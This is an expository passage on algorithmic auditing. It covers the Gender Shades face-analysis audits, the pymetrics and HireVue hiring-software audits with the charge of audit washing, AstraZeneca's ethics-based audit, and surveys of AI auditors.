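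IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, against 17.0% in the follow-up. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence, while the outside auditors counted every answer. A similar dispute arose when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence setting it recommended for public safety. The ACLU replied that it had used the default of 80%, which real customers were likely to use. Vecchione and colleagues support the ACLU's general point that audits should test systems under actual conditions of use, not ideal ones.

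### The products and later tests

These error rates are now historical. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law on the subject. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would end features that "purport to infer" emotions, gender, age and other traits. It withdrew the gender feature even though its product was the most accurate of the five by the measure used in Gender Shades. Existing customers lost that feature after 30 June 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*.

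Companies still sell other forms of face analysis, including software that estimates age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) describes smaller gaps between demographic groups in the newest products.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, found that most of 189 face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. When comparing two photos, some algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones.

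Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but some products still have large gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from searches of a large photo database. In one, the false match rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times higher, and in a third, no group of women exceeded three times the Eastern European rate. NIST warns that the results depend partly on who is in the database, since having more people from a group creates more chances of a false match. The database held about three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which can explain only a little of the first gap. West African women were the smallest group, so the database's makeup cannot explain the second gap at all.

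### What an audit without consent can reach

Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' consent because the companies sold access to anyone. Like any software developer, they could send in photos and record the labels. They also knew the correct labels in advance, so they could count a label of "male" on a photo of a female senator as an error. Many auditors have no such answers to check against. For example, an outsider who sees a hiring tool reject an applicant usually cannot tell whether she would have done the job well.

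Raji and Buolamwini attribute part of the effect to how the researchers released the results. Security researchers often warn a company of a flaw privately and give it time to respond before publishing, and the Gender Shades researchers did much the same. They also named three competitors at once, so each had a reason to fix its product before the others did. Gebru was not a complete outsider, though Raji and Buolamwini describe the auditors as independent. She worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Microsoft was one of the three companies audited.

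Outsiders can test only what a system lets them query. Workday sells its screening software to employers, so a rejected applicant cannot submit 1,000 test résumés to compare the scores. Even when anyone can query a product, an outside auditor may not see how customers use it. Gender Shades did not examine how police departments used face recognition, and their practices have turned out to matter a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine wrongful US arrests linked to false matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. A more accurate algorithm might have helped, but so would a rule against searching with such a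 picture.

Equal accuracy also does not settle whether anyone should use face analysis at all. A product that classifies people as male or female will misdescribe some transgender people however well it scores, and Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the two categories even though they used them. Better recognition can also make surveillance more effective. Efforts to make accuracy more equal can themselves do harm. To address the gaps that Gender Shades had found, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photos on the website Flickr, without asking the people in them. This promoted fairness but compromised privacy, another principle that companies commonly endorse. Gender Shades had no criterion for privacy, so repeating its test could have detected the improvement in accuracy but not the harm to privacy.

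### When audits lead to change

Few audits have had as much effect as Gender Shades. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments, and found that only some led to consequences such as a changed product, a fine or a new policy. Among academic audits of products and models, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. Most of these studies ended with publication and made no concrete demand of anyone.

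Journalists had the clearest results. Birhane and colleagues link investigations by ProPublica and the technology news organisation The Markup to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, and to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing ads. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

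According to Birhane and colleagues, the more effective audits named a specific target and made specific demands. Their auditors planned how to publicise the findings, and often worked with the people affected or with someone who could compel a response, such as a court or regulator. These factors seemed to matter more than whether the auditor was an insider or outsider, or whether the audit took place before or after release. However, a narrow audit could draw attention away from problems outside its scope.

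This evidence is suggestive at best. The reviewers compared a broad sample of academic papers with prominent organisations outside academia, which are prominent partly because their work had results. A paper's effects may also take years to appear. But the pattern is consistent with the pollution audits in Gujarat, where a regulator was ready to act on the auditors' findings.

### Legal risk and access

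Outside auditors can get into trouble for their work. Many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms of service, and American researchers long feared that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake accounts would not be committing a crime under the act. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or block researchers' access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads that volunteers had seen on the site and shared with them. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

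Housing testers have had firmer legal support. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue under the Fair Housing Act if an agent had falsely told her that no apartments were available, even if she had never intended to rent one.

Outsiders who audit algorithms ask for access to data that they cannot collect themselves and for a "safe harbour", a legal guarantee that companies cannot punish them for good-faith research. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides some of this access by letting approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. A safe harbour would have helped the New York University researchers, who could already collect the ads they wanted to study. It would do little for someone auditing a hiring tool that only employers can use, because she could not test the tool unless the vendor or an employer was required to give her access.

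## Audits commissioned by hiring-software companies

In 2020 two American vendors of hiring software paid auditors to examine products that outsiders could not test. The startup pymetrics, which screened job applicants with computer games, hired computer scientists at Northeastern University. HireVue, which scored recorded video interviews, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. No law required either audit, so each company could negotiate the scope with its auditor.

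### What pymetrics and its auditors agreed

An employer that used pymetrics typically had 50 to 100 of its best employees play twelve games based on psychological experiments. A pymetrics data scientist then trained a model to pick out applicants who played like them. If most of those employees were white men, the model might favour the way white men tended to play. Pymetrics therefore promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that no group's pass rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on data from more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race.

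The audit was about this promise. The company agreed that the researchers would examine how it trained and tested its models, but they did not tell it beforehand which specific questions they would investigate. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), list five:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
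- Did the models use sex or race as an input?
- Could faulty or deliberately biased data get an unfair model past the tests?
- Did pymetrics have checks against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Did its way of preparing data make the fairness tests misleading?

The researchers agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex, although Gender Shades had found the most errors among darker-skinned women. A tool can pass when each trait is tested separately and fail when they are combined. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool advances 60 white women, 60 Black men, 50 white men and 40 Black women. It advances women at 91% of the men's rate and Black applicants at 91% of the white rate, but Black women at only 67% of the rate for white women. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in such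 combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute.

Under a contract that Northeastern University published, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 as a grant, rather than paying the researchers personally. The researchers report receiving all of the money before they delivered their findings, so the company could not withhold payment over a bad result. The contract did not guarantee that payment would come first, since the last third was due within 30 days of the project's end and the report within 60.

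Pymetrics had 30 days to review anything the researchers planned to publish. It could require them to remove trade secrets and mention its repairs, but it could not edit the findings or block publication. The researchers kept their tests secret from the company until they had finished. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, also promised not to work for a competitor, which protected the company's secrets more than the audit's independence.

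### What the researchers tested and found

Pymetrics gave the researchers the source code, the working files for seven models built for clients, and the full data for one of those models. The researchers had to trust that this material was genuine, and pymetrics drew the random sample that determined five of the seven sets of files. As a partial check, they watched a data scientist build and release a model, and the process matched the files.

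The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use sex or race as inputs. To answer the third question, the researchers acted as a dishonest employer might and fed the software data in which, for example, white men were heavily over-represented. The software either found a model that satisfied the rule despite the bad data or failed to find one, and it let no unfair model through.

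Nothing in pymetrics's software stopped a dishonest data scientist from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The researchers considered this a reasonable safeguard.

When players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, who carried out the audit, report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that Black players tended to have more gaps and that demographic groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. Of the seven methods the team tried for filling gaps, the median was the worst at reproducing real data. But when the team repeated the fairness test with better methods, the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

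The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within its stated limits. One important limit was that they could not directly check whether the 10,000 test players resembled the people who would apply for a given job. If the two groups differed, a model could pass the test and still break the rule when used on real applicants. The company said it retested models on real applicants after release, but the researchers did not audit that step.

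### ORCAA's conversation with HireVue

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, the complaint alleged that HireVue had failed to meet published AI principles. In December 2019 HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an outside auditor.

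In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software used video answers and games to score applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, and then ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) calls the process "an extended conversation". The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and how those failures would affect them. They arranged the answers in a grid, worked with HireVue to pick out the most serious concerns, and drew up a list of remedies.

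This approach revealed a problem that might not have shown up in a comparison of final scores. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech to analyse. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether the affected candidates fared better. It also relied on HireVue's account of which remedies were complete.

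ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data in its audit of HireVue, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, found the audit of pymetrics much more thorough than ORCAA's. He notes that ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents to conclude that the assessment met the legal standard. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics reran the fairness test itself.

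### How HireVue presented the result

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It called the audited product "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that this was "not a comprehensive audit". In the announcement, HireVue said that the audit concerned early-career hiring but left out both warnings.

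According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, anyone who wanted to check the announcement against the report had to accept a legal agreement first. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had misdescribed the audit. HireVue also told The Markup that it had been transparent, since it had made the report available and specified the scenario.

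The same announcement said that HireVue had removed facial analysis from its new assessments. The company had begun this change before the auditors started work, although a reader could easily have thought that they had prompted it. Parker told VentureBeat that the change followed negative news coverage and an internal review. Critics with no access to the software seem to have influenced this decision more than the paid auditor did.

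It is also unclear who wanted the audit to be so narrow. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Engler wrote, in an article that Low (2021) reposted, that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. The report itself mentions only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, and O'Neil said she could not comment. Northeastern published its contract, so readers do not have to guess who set the scope of its audit.

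### Job performance and disabled applicants

Neither audit tested whether the software identified people who would do the job well. This is a serious gap even in an audit of fairness, because a tool that picked applicants at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule. The Northeastern researchers said judging the games was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own studies, and they urged the company to publish the results.

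ORCAA checked whether HireVue's algorithms could predict the scores that trained human reviewers would give applicants, or that applicants would earn on psychometric tests. An algorithm can reproduce reviewers' scores accurately even if those scores have little to do with the job. HireVue also sold custom assessments that predicted outcomes such as sales, but ORCAA's audit did not cover them.

HireVue commissioned a separate audit on this question from Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist, and published a summary (HireVue, 2021). Landers spent 18 hours in meetings and reading documents before drafting the report. HireVue reported that, across 20 studies, its scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and staff turnover. That would be a strong result for a hiring test, but Landers found that the outcomes weren't described in enough detail to interpret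 the figure. Many of the estimates for the games appeared to come from the same people whose data HireVue had used to develop the scoring, which tends to make a test look better than it is. Landers still judged the company's claims "generally justified".

Disabled applicants received even less attention, and none of the five questions about pymetrics concerned them. The games had adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia, but the audit did not establish how well these worked. ORCAA did hear concerns about disability, such as that people with speech disorders might find video recording disconcerting. But employers often did not collect data on disability, so HireVue usually could not compare disabled applicants' scores with other people's.

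HireVue offered adjustments on request and recommended another form of assessment when it could not make them. Landers observed that the company in this way avoided claiming that its scores were valid for disabled people. An applicant with a stammer who did not ask for an adjustment would be scored like everyone else, without evidence that the score meant the same thing for her.

### The charge of audit washing

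Using HireVue as an example, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harms it should expose. The company gets credit for an examination that never took place or covered much less than people assume. Their argument and Engler's suggest four conditions that make audit washing likely: an unclear scope, no shared standard, an auditor who depends on the auditee's money, and a company that controls what the public learns.

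ORCAA was candid in its report about the audit's scope, and the confusion began with HireVue's announcement. The Northeastern team was equally explicit about what it had left out. A narrow audit becomes misleading when the company advertises it as something broader.

According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, the head of ForHumanity, argued that neither company's report counted as an audit because there was no shared standard. That seems too harsh on the pymetrics audit, which at least had a definite criterion. But the company had chosen that criterion, the four-fifths rule, which its chief executive, Frida Polli, had called a "minimum standard for avoiding bias". pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car, but a carmaker cannot exclude most of those tests in advance.

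Both companies paid their auditors. Engler points out that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended on such work. Two cases cannot show that money caused the difference, especially as ORCAA's method relied on interviews by design. Auditors known for being thorough may also get few clients. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she did not get a job was lawyers' concern that the company would lose "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem it could not fix.

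The two audits differed most in how their reports were released. HireVue controlled access to ORCAA's report, while Northeastern published its own, along with the contract and budget. At pymetrics's request, the Northeastern researchers removed a section on how the company trained its models, though their academic paper includes a less detailed account. Four of that paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that these four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

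Full publication would not have been enough either. Goodman and Trehu also discuss a civil-rights audit that Facebook commissioned. The auditors published harsh criticism of the company in 2020. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and it had no obligation to do so.

### What cooperation buys

Wilson and colleagues defend what they call cooperative audits, in which independent experts see the code without the company having to fear for its trade secrets. No outsider could have attacked pymetrics's training process or discovered that Black players had more missing data. The researchers also credit much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already documented practices that they could check objectively.

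The pymetrics case supports this defence, but the HireVue case shows that an offer of access is not enough. If Zuloaga's account is right, ORCAA could have inspected the code and data but chose a different approach. Cooperation also limited the pymetrics audit. The researchers could check whether the company kept its promise, but they had agreed not to ask whether the promise was good enough. That limit is fair as long as the company claims only to have kept the promise.

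Deborah Raji, who has audited face-analysis software as an outsider, wants to remove the need for such bargains. Her plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, would give auditors legally protected access and create a national board to certify them and set standards. A regulator can also set part of an audit's scope. In January 2023 HireVue (2023) announced a new audit under New York City's proposed rules. The audit would cover race, sex and the combination of the two.

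## AstraZeneca's audit against its own principles

The audits of pymetrics and HireVue each examined one vendor's hiring software. A large company's AI principles may apply to dozens of departments that use AI. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside firm check whether its staff were following the AI principles its board had published a year earlier. A team of mostly Google employees had already described in detail how a company could audit an AI system against such principles.

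### A method for internal auditors

Deborah Raji and eight co-authors from Google designed the method in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for a company's own employees, who work alongside the development team and can see unfinished versions of the model. The paper describes five stages and includes the follow-up in the fifth, but the table lists the follow-up separately.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Decision it informs |
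|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose, whom it may affect and which principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Which possible harms to investigate |
| Mapping | Interview the people building the system and list ways it could fail | Map of the people involved, interview findings | Which risks to test first |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's records | Checklist, descriptions of the model and data | Whether the records are complete enough to continue |
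| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Which risks are the most serious |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | Final risk analysis | Whether to release, change or abandon the system |
| Post-audit | Agree on repairs and file the evidence | Repair plan, history of the design, summary report | What the team must fix, and when |

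Raji and her co-authors illustrate the stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors expect little harm beyond annoying or excluding some customers. During mapping, they realise the booth may fail autistic people, or people who think they should keep a straight face in a formal photograph. They learn from the records that about 78% of the people in the training photos were 45 or younger. After testing the model on pictures chosen to confuse it, the auditors might tell the company to retrain it on more varied faces and to let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger.

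A second hypothetical product, which screens families for child abuse, goes through the same stages. A missed case could leave a child dead, and a false alarm could separate a family, so the company might delay the project or cancel it.

Auditors who use this method, like other AI auditors, have no agreed way to judge how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and her co-authors acknowledge this and suggest that AI ethics could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they propose none.

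They also warn that internal auditors share their employer's interests and could end up merely protecting its reputation. The method adds another risk, because auditors may write missing records themselves and would then be relying on their own work as evidence, much as Andersen's auditors did at Enron.

### How AstraZeneca built its rules

At the time of the audit, AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, England, had more than 76,000 employees and annual sales of about $26 billion. It used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and pick out the most urgent reports of side effects. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe how the company prepared for and went through the audit. Over 12 months, they sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once.

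The board published five principles in November 2020. A compliance document then broke each one down into more specific commitments.

| Principle | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Private and secure | Respect privacy, use data only in ways compatible with its intended use, and design secure systems |
| Explainable and transparent | Be open about systems' strengths and limits, document algorithms and make decisions explainable |
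| Fair | Endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets, and treat people equitably in the design, process and outcomes |
| Accountable | Match governance to the level of risk, and use testing to anticipate harm |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Keep people in charge of AI systems, and respect dignity and autonomy |

These commitments are more specific than the principles, but few are specific enough to be audit criteria. An auditor can check whether a team documented its algorithm, but would find it much harder to show that the team failed to "endeavour" to use inclusive data, since almost any effort would count.

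AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently, so the company let each set up its own AI governance as long as it followed the company's principles. To support them, AstraZeneca created an online playbook on developing and testing AI systems, a board to review high-risk uses, and an internal advice service. The audit was the last of these company-wide measures.

Writing the principles took more than six months, and introducing them across the business took another year. About four people worked full-time on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. AstraZeneca (2023) says it published its operating procedure for responsible AI in October 2021. The audit took place in the last quarter of that year, when some of the rules were only weeks old.

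### Fourteen weeks of interviews and documents

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, and a large professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi had signed a confidentiality agreement and do not name the firm. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and then looked more closely at selected projects that built or used AI systems. They checked whether the company's processes were sound and complete, and whether staff followed them.

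The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They did not review code or datasets in detail, or test what any system produced. This surprised some employees. One said that the discussion was only about basic assumptions and complete paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

The employee had a point, because AstraZeneca's auditors had nothing comparable to a financial auditor's stock count to check what they were told. The company also had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for closer review, and managers with troubled projects had a reason not to suggest them.

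Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because reviewing processes requires less access to confidential material than reviewing code does, and because a better process can improve systems that the company has not built yet. These are real advantages, but they don't explain why the auditors ran no tests. Auditors can test a system without seeing its code, as Buolamwini and Gebru had already done when they found large errors in three face-analysis products.

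The published study contains no overall verdict. Mökander and Floridi say that AstraZeneca received valuable feedback on its governance, but they don't say how many projects the auditors examined or whether any fell short. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers. HireVue had announced its audit in a press release, whereas the passage on ethical AI in AstraZeneca's sustainability report for 2021 mentions an industry award and a high outside ranking but not the audit. That makes audit washing less of a worry here, though it leaves outsiders with little to examine.

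The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of AstraZeneca employees' time, roughly a year's work for one person. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) reports that the auditor's fee was extra but does not disclose the amount. A company of AstraZeneca's size can easily afford this, but a start-up with 20 employees might not be able to. Mökander and Floridi argue that audits can save money, because a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in the testing phase as in the design phase. However, an audit without technical tests is unlikely to find many bugs.

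### From "fair" to a question about datasets

The principle of fairness shows how much of the board's promise could be lost by the time the auditors asked their questions. The board promised that AstraZeneca's use of AI would be fair. In the compliance document, this became a commitment to inclusive datasets and to equitable design, process and outcomes. To check the commitment on datasets, the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data, and accepted the staff's explanations and sample documents as evidence.

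While answering these questions, a team that trained a model on patients from one wealthy city might realise that the model could fail elsewhere. The auditors also asked staff what evidence could show that a system was fair, which required staff to think about what "fair" meant for their own project.

A model can produce unfair outcomes even when its developers give good answers about the data. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to give readings that are too high for Black patients. Suppose a team used oximeter readings from thousands of patients of every race to train a model that predicts who needs urgent care. The team could truthfully describe its dataset as inclusive and show the auditor complete records, yet the model might still underestimate how ill Black patients were. An auditor could discover this by comparing the model's errors for Black and white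 patients, but nobody made such comparisons in the AstraZeneca audit, so the commitment to fair outcomes went untested.

The auditors could check even less about systems from outside suppliers. When they asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data." The employee had asked the partner company for it without success. Mökander and Floridi do not say whether the auditors counted this as a failure to meet the principle. They recommend that companies put their AI principles into purchasing rules and contracts, because managers could otherwise avoid scrutiny by outsourcing their riskiest projects.

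At a conference in June 2022, AstraZeneca's head of AI governance, Wale Alimi, said the company was still working out how to show that AI systems it had bought from suppliers met its principles (quoted in Gülen, 2022, *Ethical AI*).

The European Medicines Agency has issued principles for AI in drug development that call for similar records, with detailed, verifiable documentation of where data came from and how it was processed. They also call for validation in proportion to the risk. AstraZeneca may well have validated its own models, but its ethics auditors did not repeat any of those tests.

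### Deciding what counts as AI

Before auditing its use of AI, AstraZeneca had to decide which systems counted as AI. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," said one manager, explaining that the team's large-scale analysis used only standard statistical techniques.

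After what Mökander, Sheth and colleagues call "countless meetings", AstraZeneca settled on a list of capabilities and examples instead of a precise definition. The rules did not cover a researcher using a t-test (a common check of whether two groups' averages differ) to analyse data. They did cover an automated statistical test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The statistics might be just as simple, but this test affected how patients were treated. The company then classed each covered system as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how far it made decisions without human judgment.

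This solution was practical and focused attention on the systems' effects on people. But the company could not determine how many AI systems it had from a list of examples, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose projects. By the time of Alimi's talk, AstraZeneca described an inventory as one of the foundations of its AI governance.

### Different divisions, different risks

The company's structure made it hard to apply one standard. Researchers often built their own AI systems and worked with patients' data, so they tended to think of risks to patients. Sales staff mostly used software as a tool for other work and thought of financial or contractual risks. If each group rated its own systems, "high risk" could mean a danger to patients in one division and a costly contract in another.

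Mökander and Floridi recommend a uniform procedure for checking compliance with laws and regulations, and locally adapted procedures for open-ended questions about risk. In their article with Sheth and other AstraZeneca employees, they instead say that a multinational cannot always hold every division to the same compliance standards, because laws differ between countries, but should put every division through harmonised risk audits. Both articles leave room for local judgment, but neither explains how an auditor could then compare one division's results with another's.

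Parts of the company also had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place. One interviewee said some colleagues heard "AI ethics" and immediately thought of privacy breaches. Mökander and Floridi found that staff paid more attention when senior executives supported the rules and when someone explained how the rules related to their daily work.

The approaching audit helped with this. Managers discussed the principles with their teams, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show the auditors. This preparation may have been the audit's most useful effect, and it began before the auditors asked any questions. It also carried the danger, which Michael Power saw in auditing generally, that people would work to satisfy the audit. One employee felt the need to remind the team that they were doing this "to do the right thing", not because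 of the audit.

### Measuring ethics

The auditors looked for signs that teams followed good software practice and had suitable safeguards. They preferred open-ended questions to a yes-or-no checklist. One auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. According to Mökander and Floridi, the audit was most productive when the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts debated how to measure a particular model's properties.

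Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of such measures is to start ethical discussion and inform design, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". They have good reason to be wary of scores, because a team with a numerical target may improve the number without improving the system. But if the audit's main product is discussion, a reader cannot use it to tell a good system from a bad one. Under Lam and colleagues' stricter definition, an audit must reach a determination, so the exercise looks more like an assessment.

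AstraZeneca did require a yes-or-no answer for high-risk projects. Alimi said the company expected the lead scientist or project manager to certify, at deployment, that they had met its ethical requirements. This makes a named person responsible, which is useful if something goes wrong, but it relies on the judgment of someone who has probably spent months working to deploy the system.

### The researchers' ties to AstraZeneca

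AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and gave Mökander access to the company through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered. In the resulting thesis, Mökander explains that AstraZeneca wanted to know whether ethics audits could help it and also wanted to be associated with research on responsible AI. Employees sometimes asked for advice on the scope of the audit or on what to measure. Mökander reports pointing them to published sources without recommending an option.

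It is not always clear whether Mökander and Floridi were only studying AstraZeneca or also helping it. In the case study, they present themselves as observers, but in the companion article, they and three AstraZeneca employees write that as a team they "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance there. The employees may have done most of the guiding, but the team does not say so.

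The researchers disclosed the funding. They also report that employees doubted the point of the audit, did not know the rules and could not get suppliers' data. These details are more believable because they do not flatter the company. Their favourable judgments, such as that the feedback was valuable, deserve more caution because readers cannot compare them with the auditor's findings or ask the auditing firm, which is anonymous, for its view.

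The study does show that such an audit is feasible. A large, decentralised company let outsiders question its staff for 14 weeks about principles that no law required it to adopt, and the audit prompted some divisions to organise their AI governance. Mökander writes in the thesis that AstraZeneca struggled to act on the results, but gives no example.

There is no evidence on whether AstraZeneca's AI systems became more ethical. Mökander and Floridi studied the difficulties of carrying out an audit and did not try to measure its effect on how systems behaved. A researcher could measure that effect by comparing a system's errors across groups of patients before the audit and a year later. They would also need to examine similar projects that the auditors had not visited, since a model might improve because its developers had obtained more data.

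## Who the auditors are and how they work

Two studies of AI auditors from about the same time suggest that AstraZeneca's audit was unusual in having no tests but normal in having no public report.

### Two studies of the occupation

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Schiff and colleagues used only interviews. Between April and August 2022 they invited 100 auditors they had found through LinkedIn, organisations' websites and their own contacts, and 34 agreed to talk.

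| | Survey | Interview study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 152, of whom 56 had worked on an audit | 34 |
| Location | 90 people in the US, 18 in the EU, 16 in the UK, and few elsewhere | 9 organisations in the US, 6 in Spain, 3 in Canada, 2 in the UK, and 1 each in Australia, India and Singapore |
| Position | 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors | 18 outside organisations and 5 that audited themselves |

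Neither sample represents all AI auditors. Only 43 to 46 auditors answered many of the survey's detailed questions, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. All 34 interviewees worked in the private sector, and nearly all their audits were for private clients. The interview study therefore leaves out most of the journalists, campaigners and academics who audit companies without permission. More than half of the 23 organisations in the interview study were start-ups, and the largest group was consultancies that specialised in AI ethics. Both teams collected their data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither study covers the audits of chatbots and AI agents that followed.

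### Why companies buy audits

Schiff and colleagues sorted 324 remarks by auditors about why companies commission audits. Regulation came up in 104 of them and reputation in 69. The auditors talked most about the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. These figures are counts of remarks, so a talkative interviewee weighs more than a quiet one. They also reflect what auditors believed about their clients, and an auditor who sells help with new laws may be inclined to think that clients worry about those laws.

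The motives were often mixed. An auditor in Singapore said companies might start out afraid of the press or regulators but soon realised they did not want to use a bad model anyway. Others said an audit depended on one or two senior leaders who believed in it.

In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies ignore ethical problems with AI unless the public pressures them. The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Three of the ten people interviewed for the field scan described a fear that an audit would take away a company's plausible deniability. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA had encountered the same fear among lawyers.

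One American auditor told Schiff and colleagues that companies "will not feel the heat for several years" from the EU's AI Act, since many had done little about the EU's data protection law. That prediction has held up well, because the EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

### What auditors examine, and whom they ask

More than three quarters of the auditors in the survey checked a system's accuracy and fairness statistics, and about as many checked the quality of its training data. Only about half examined how the company had developed the system, or whether people could report harm and appeal decisions. About a quarter looked at whistleblower protections.

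The interviewees' organisations focused more on governance. Ten of the 23 did governance audits, five did algorithmic audits, four did both, and four sold software for testing models. Their most common activities were listing risks and checking models. An internal auditor in Spain, for example, put every product through 14 questions about the company's five principles before launch. When auditors tested a model, they most often compared its results for different demographic groups.

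The auditors focused mostly on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. Auditors probably also focus on bias because they have ready-made calculations for it. Even for bias, age, race and sex were the only protected traits that more than half of the surveyed auditors considered. About 65% said they examined combinations of traits, but very few shared work that could confirm it.

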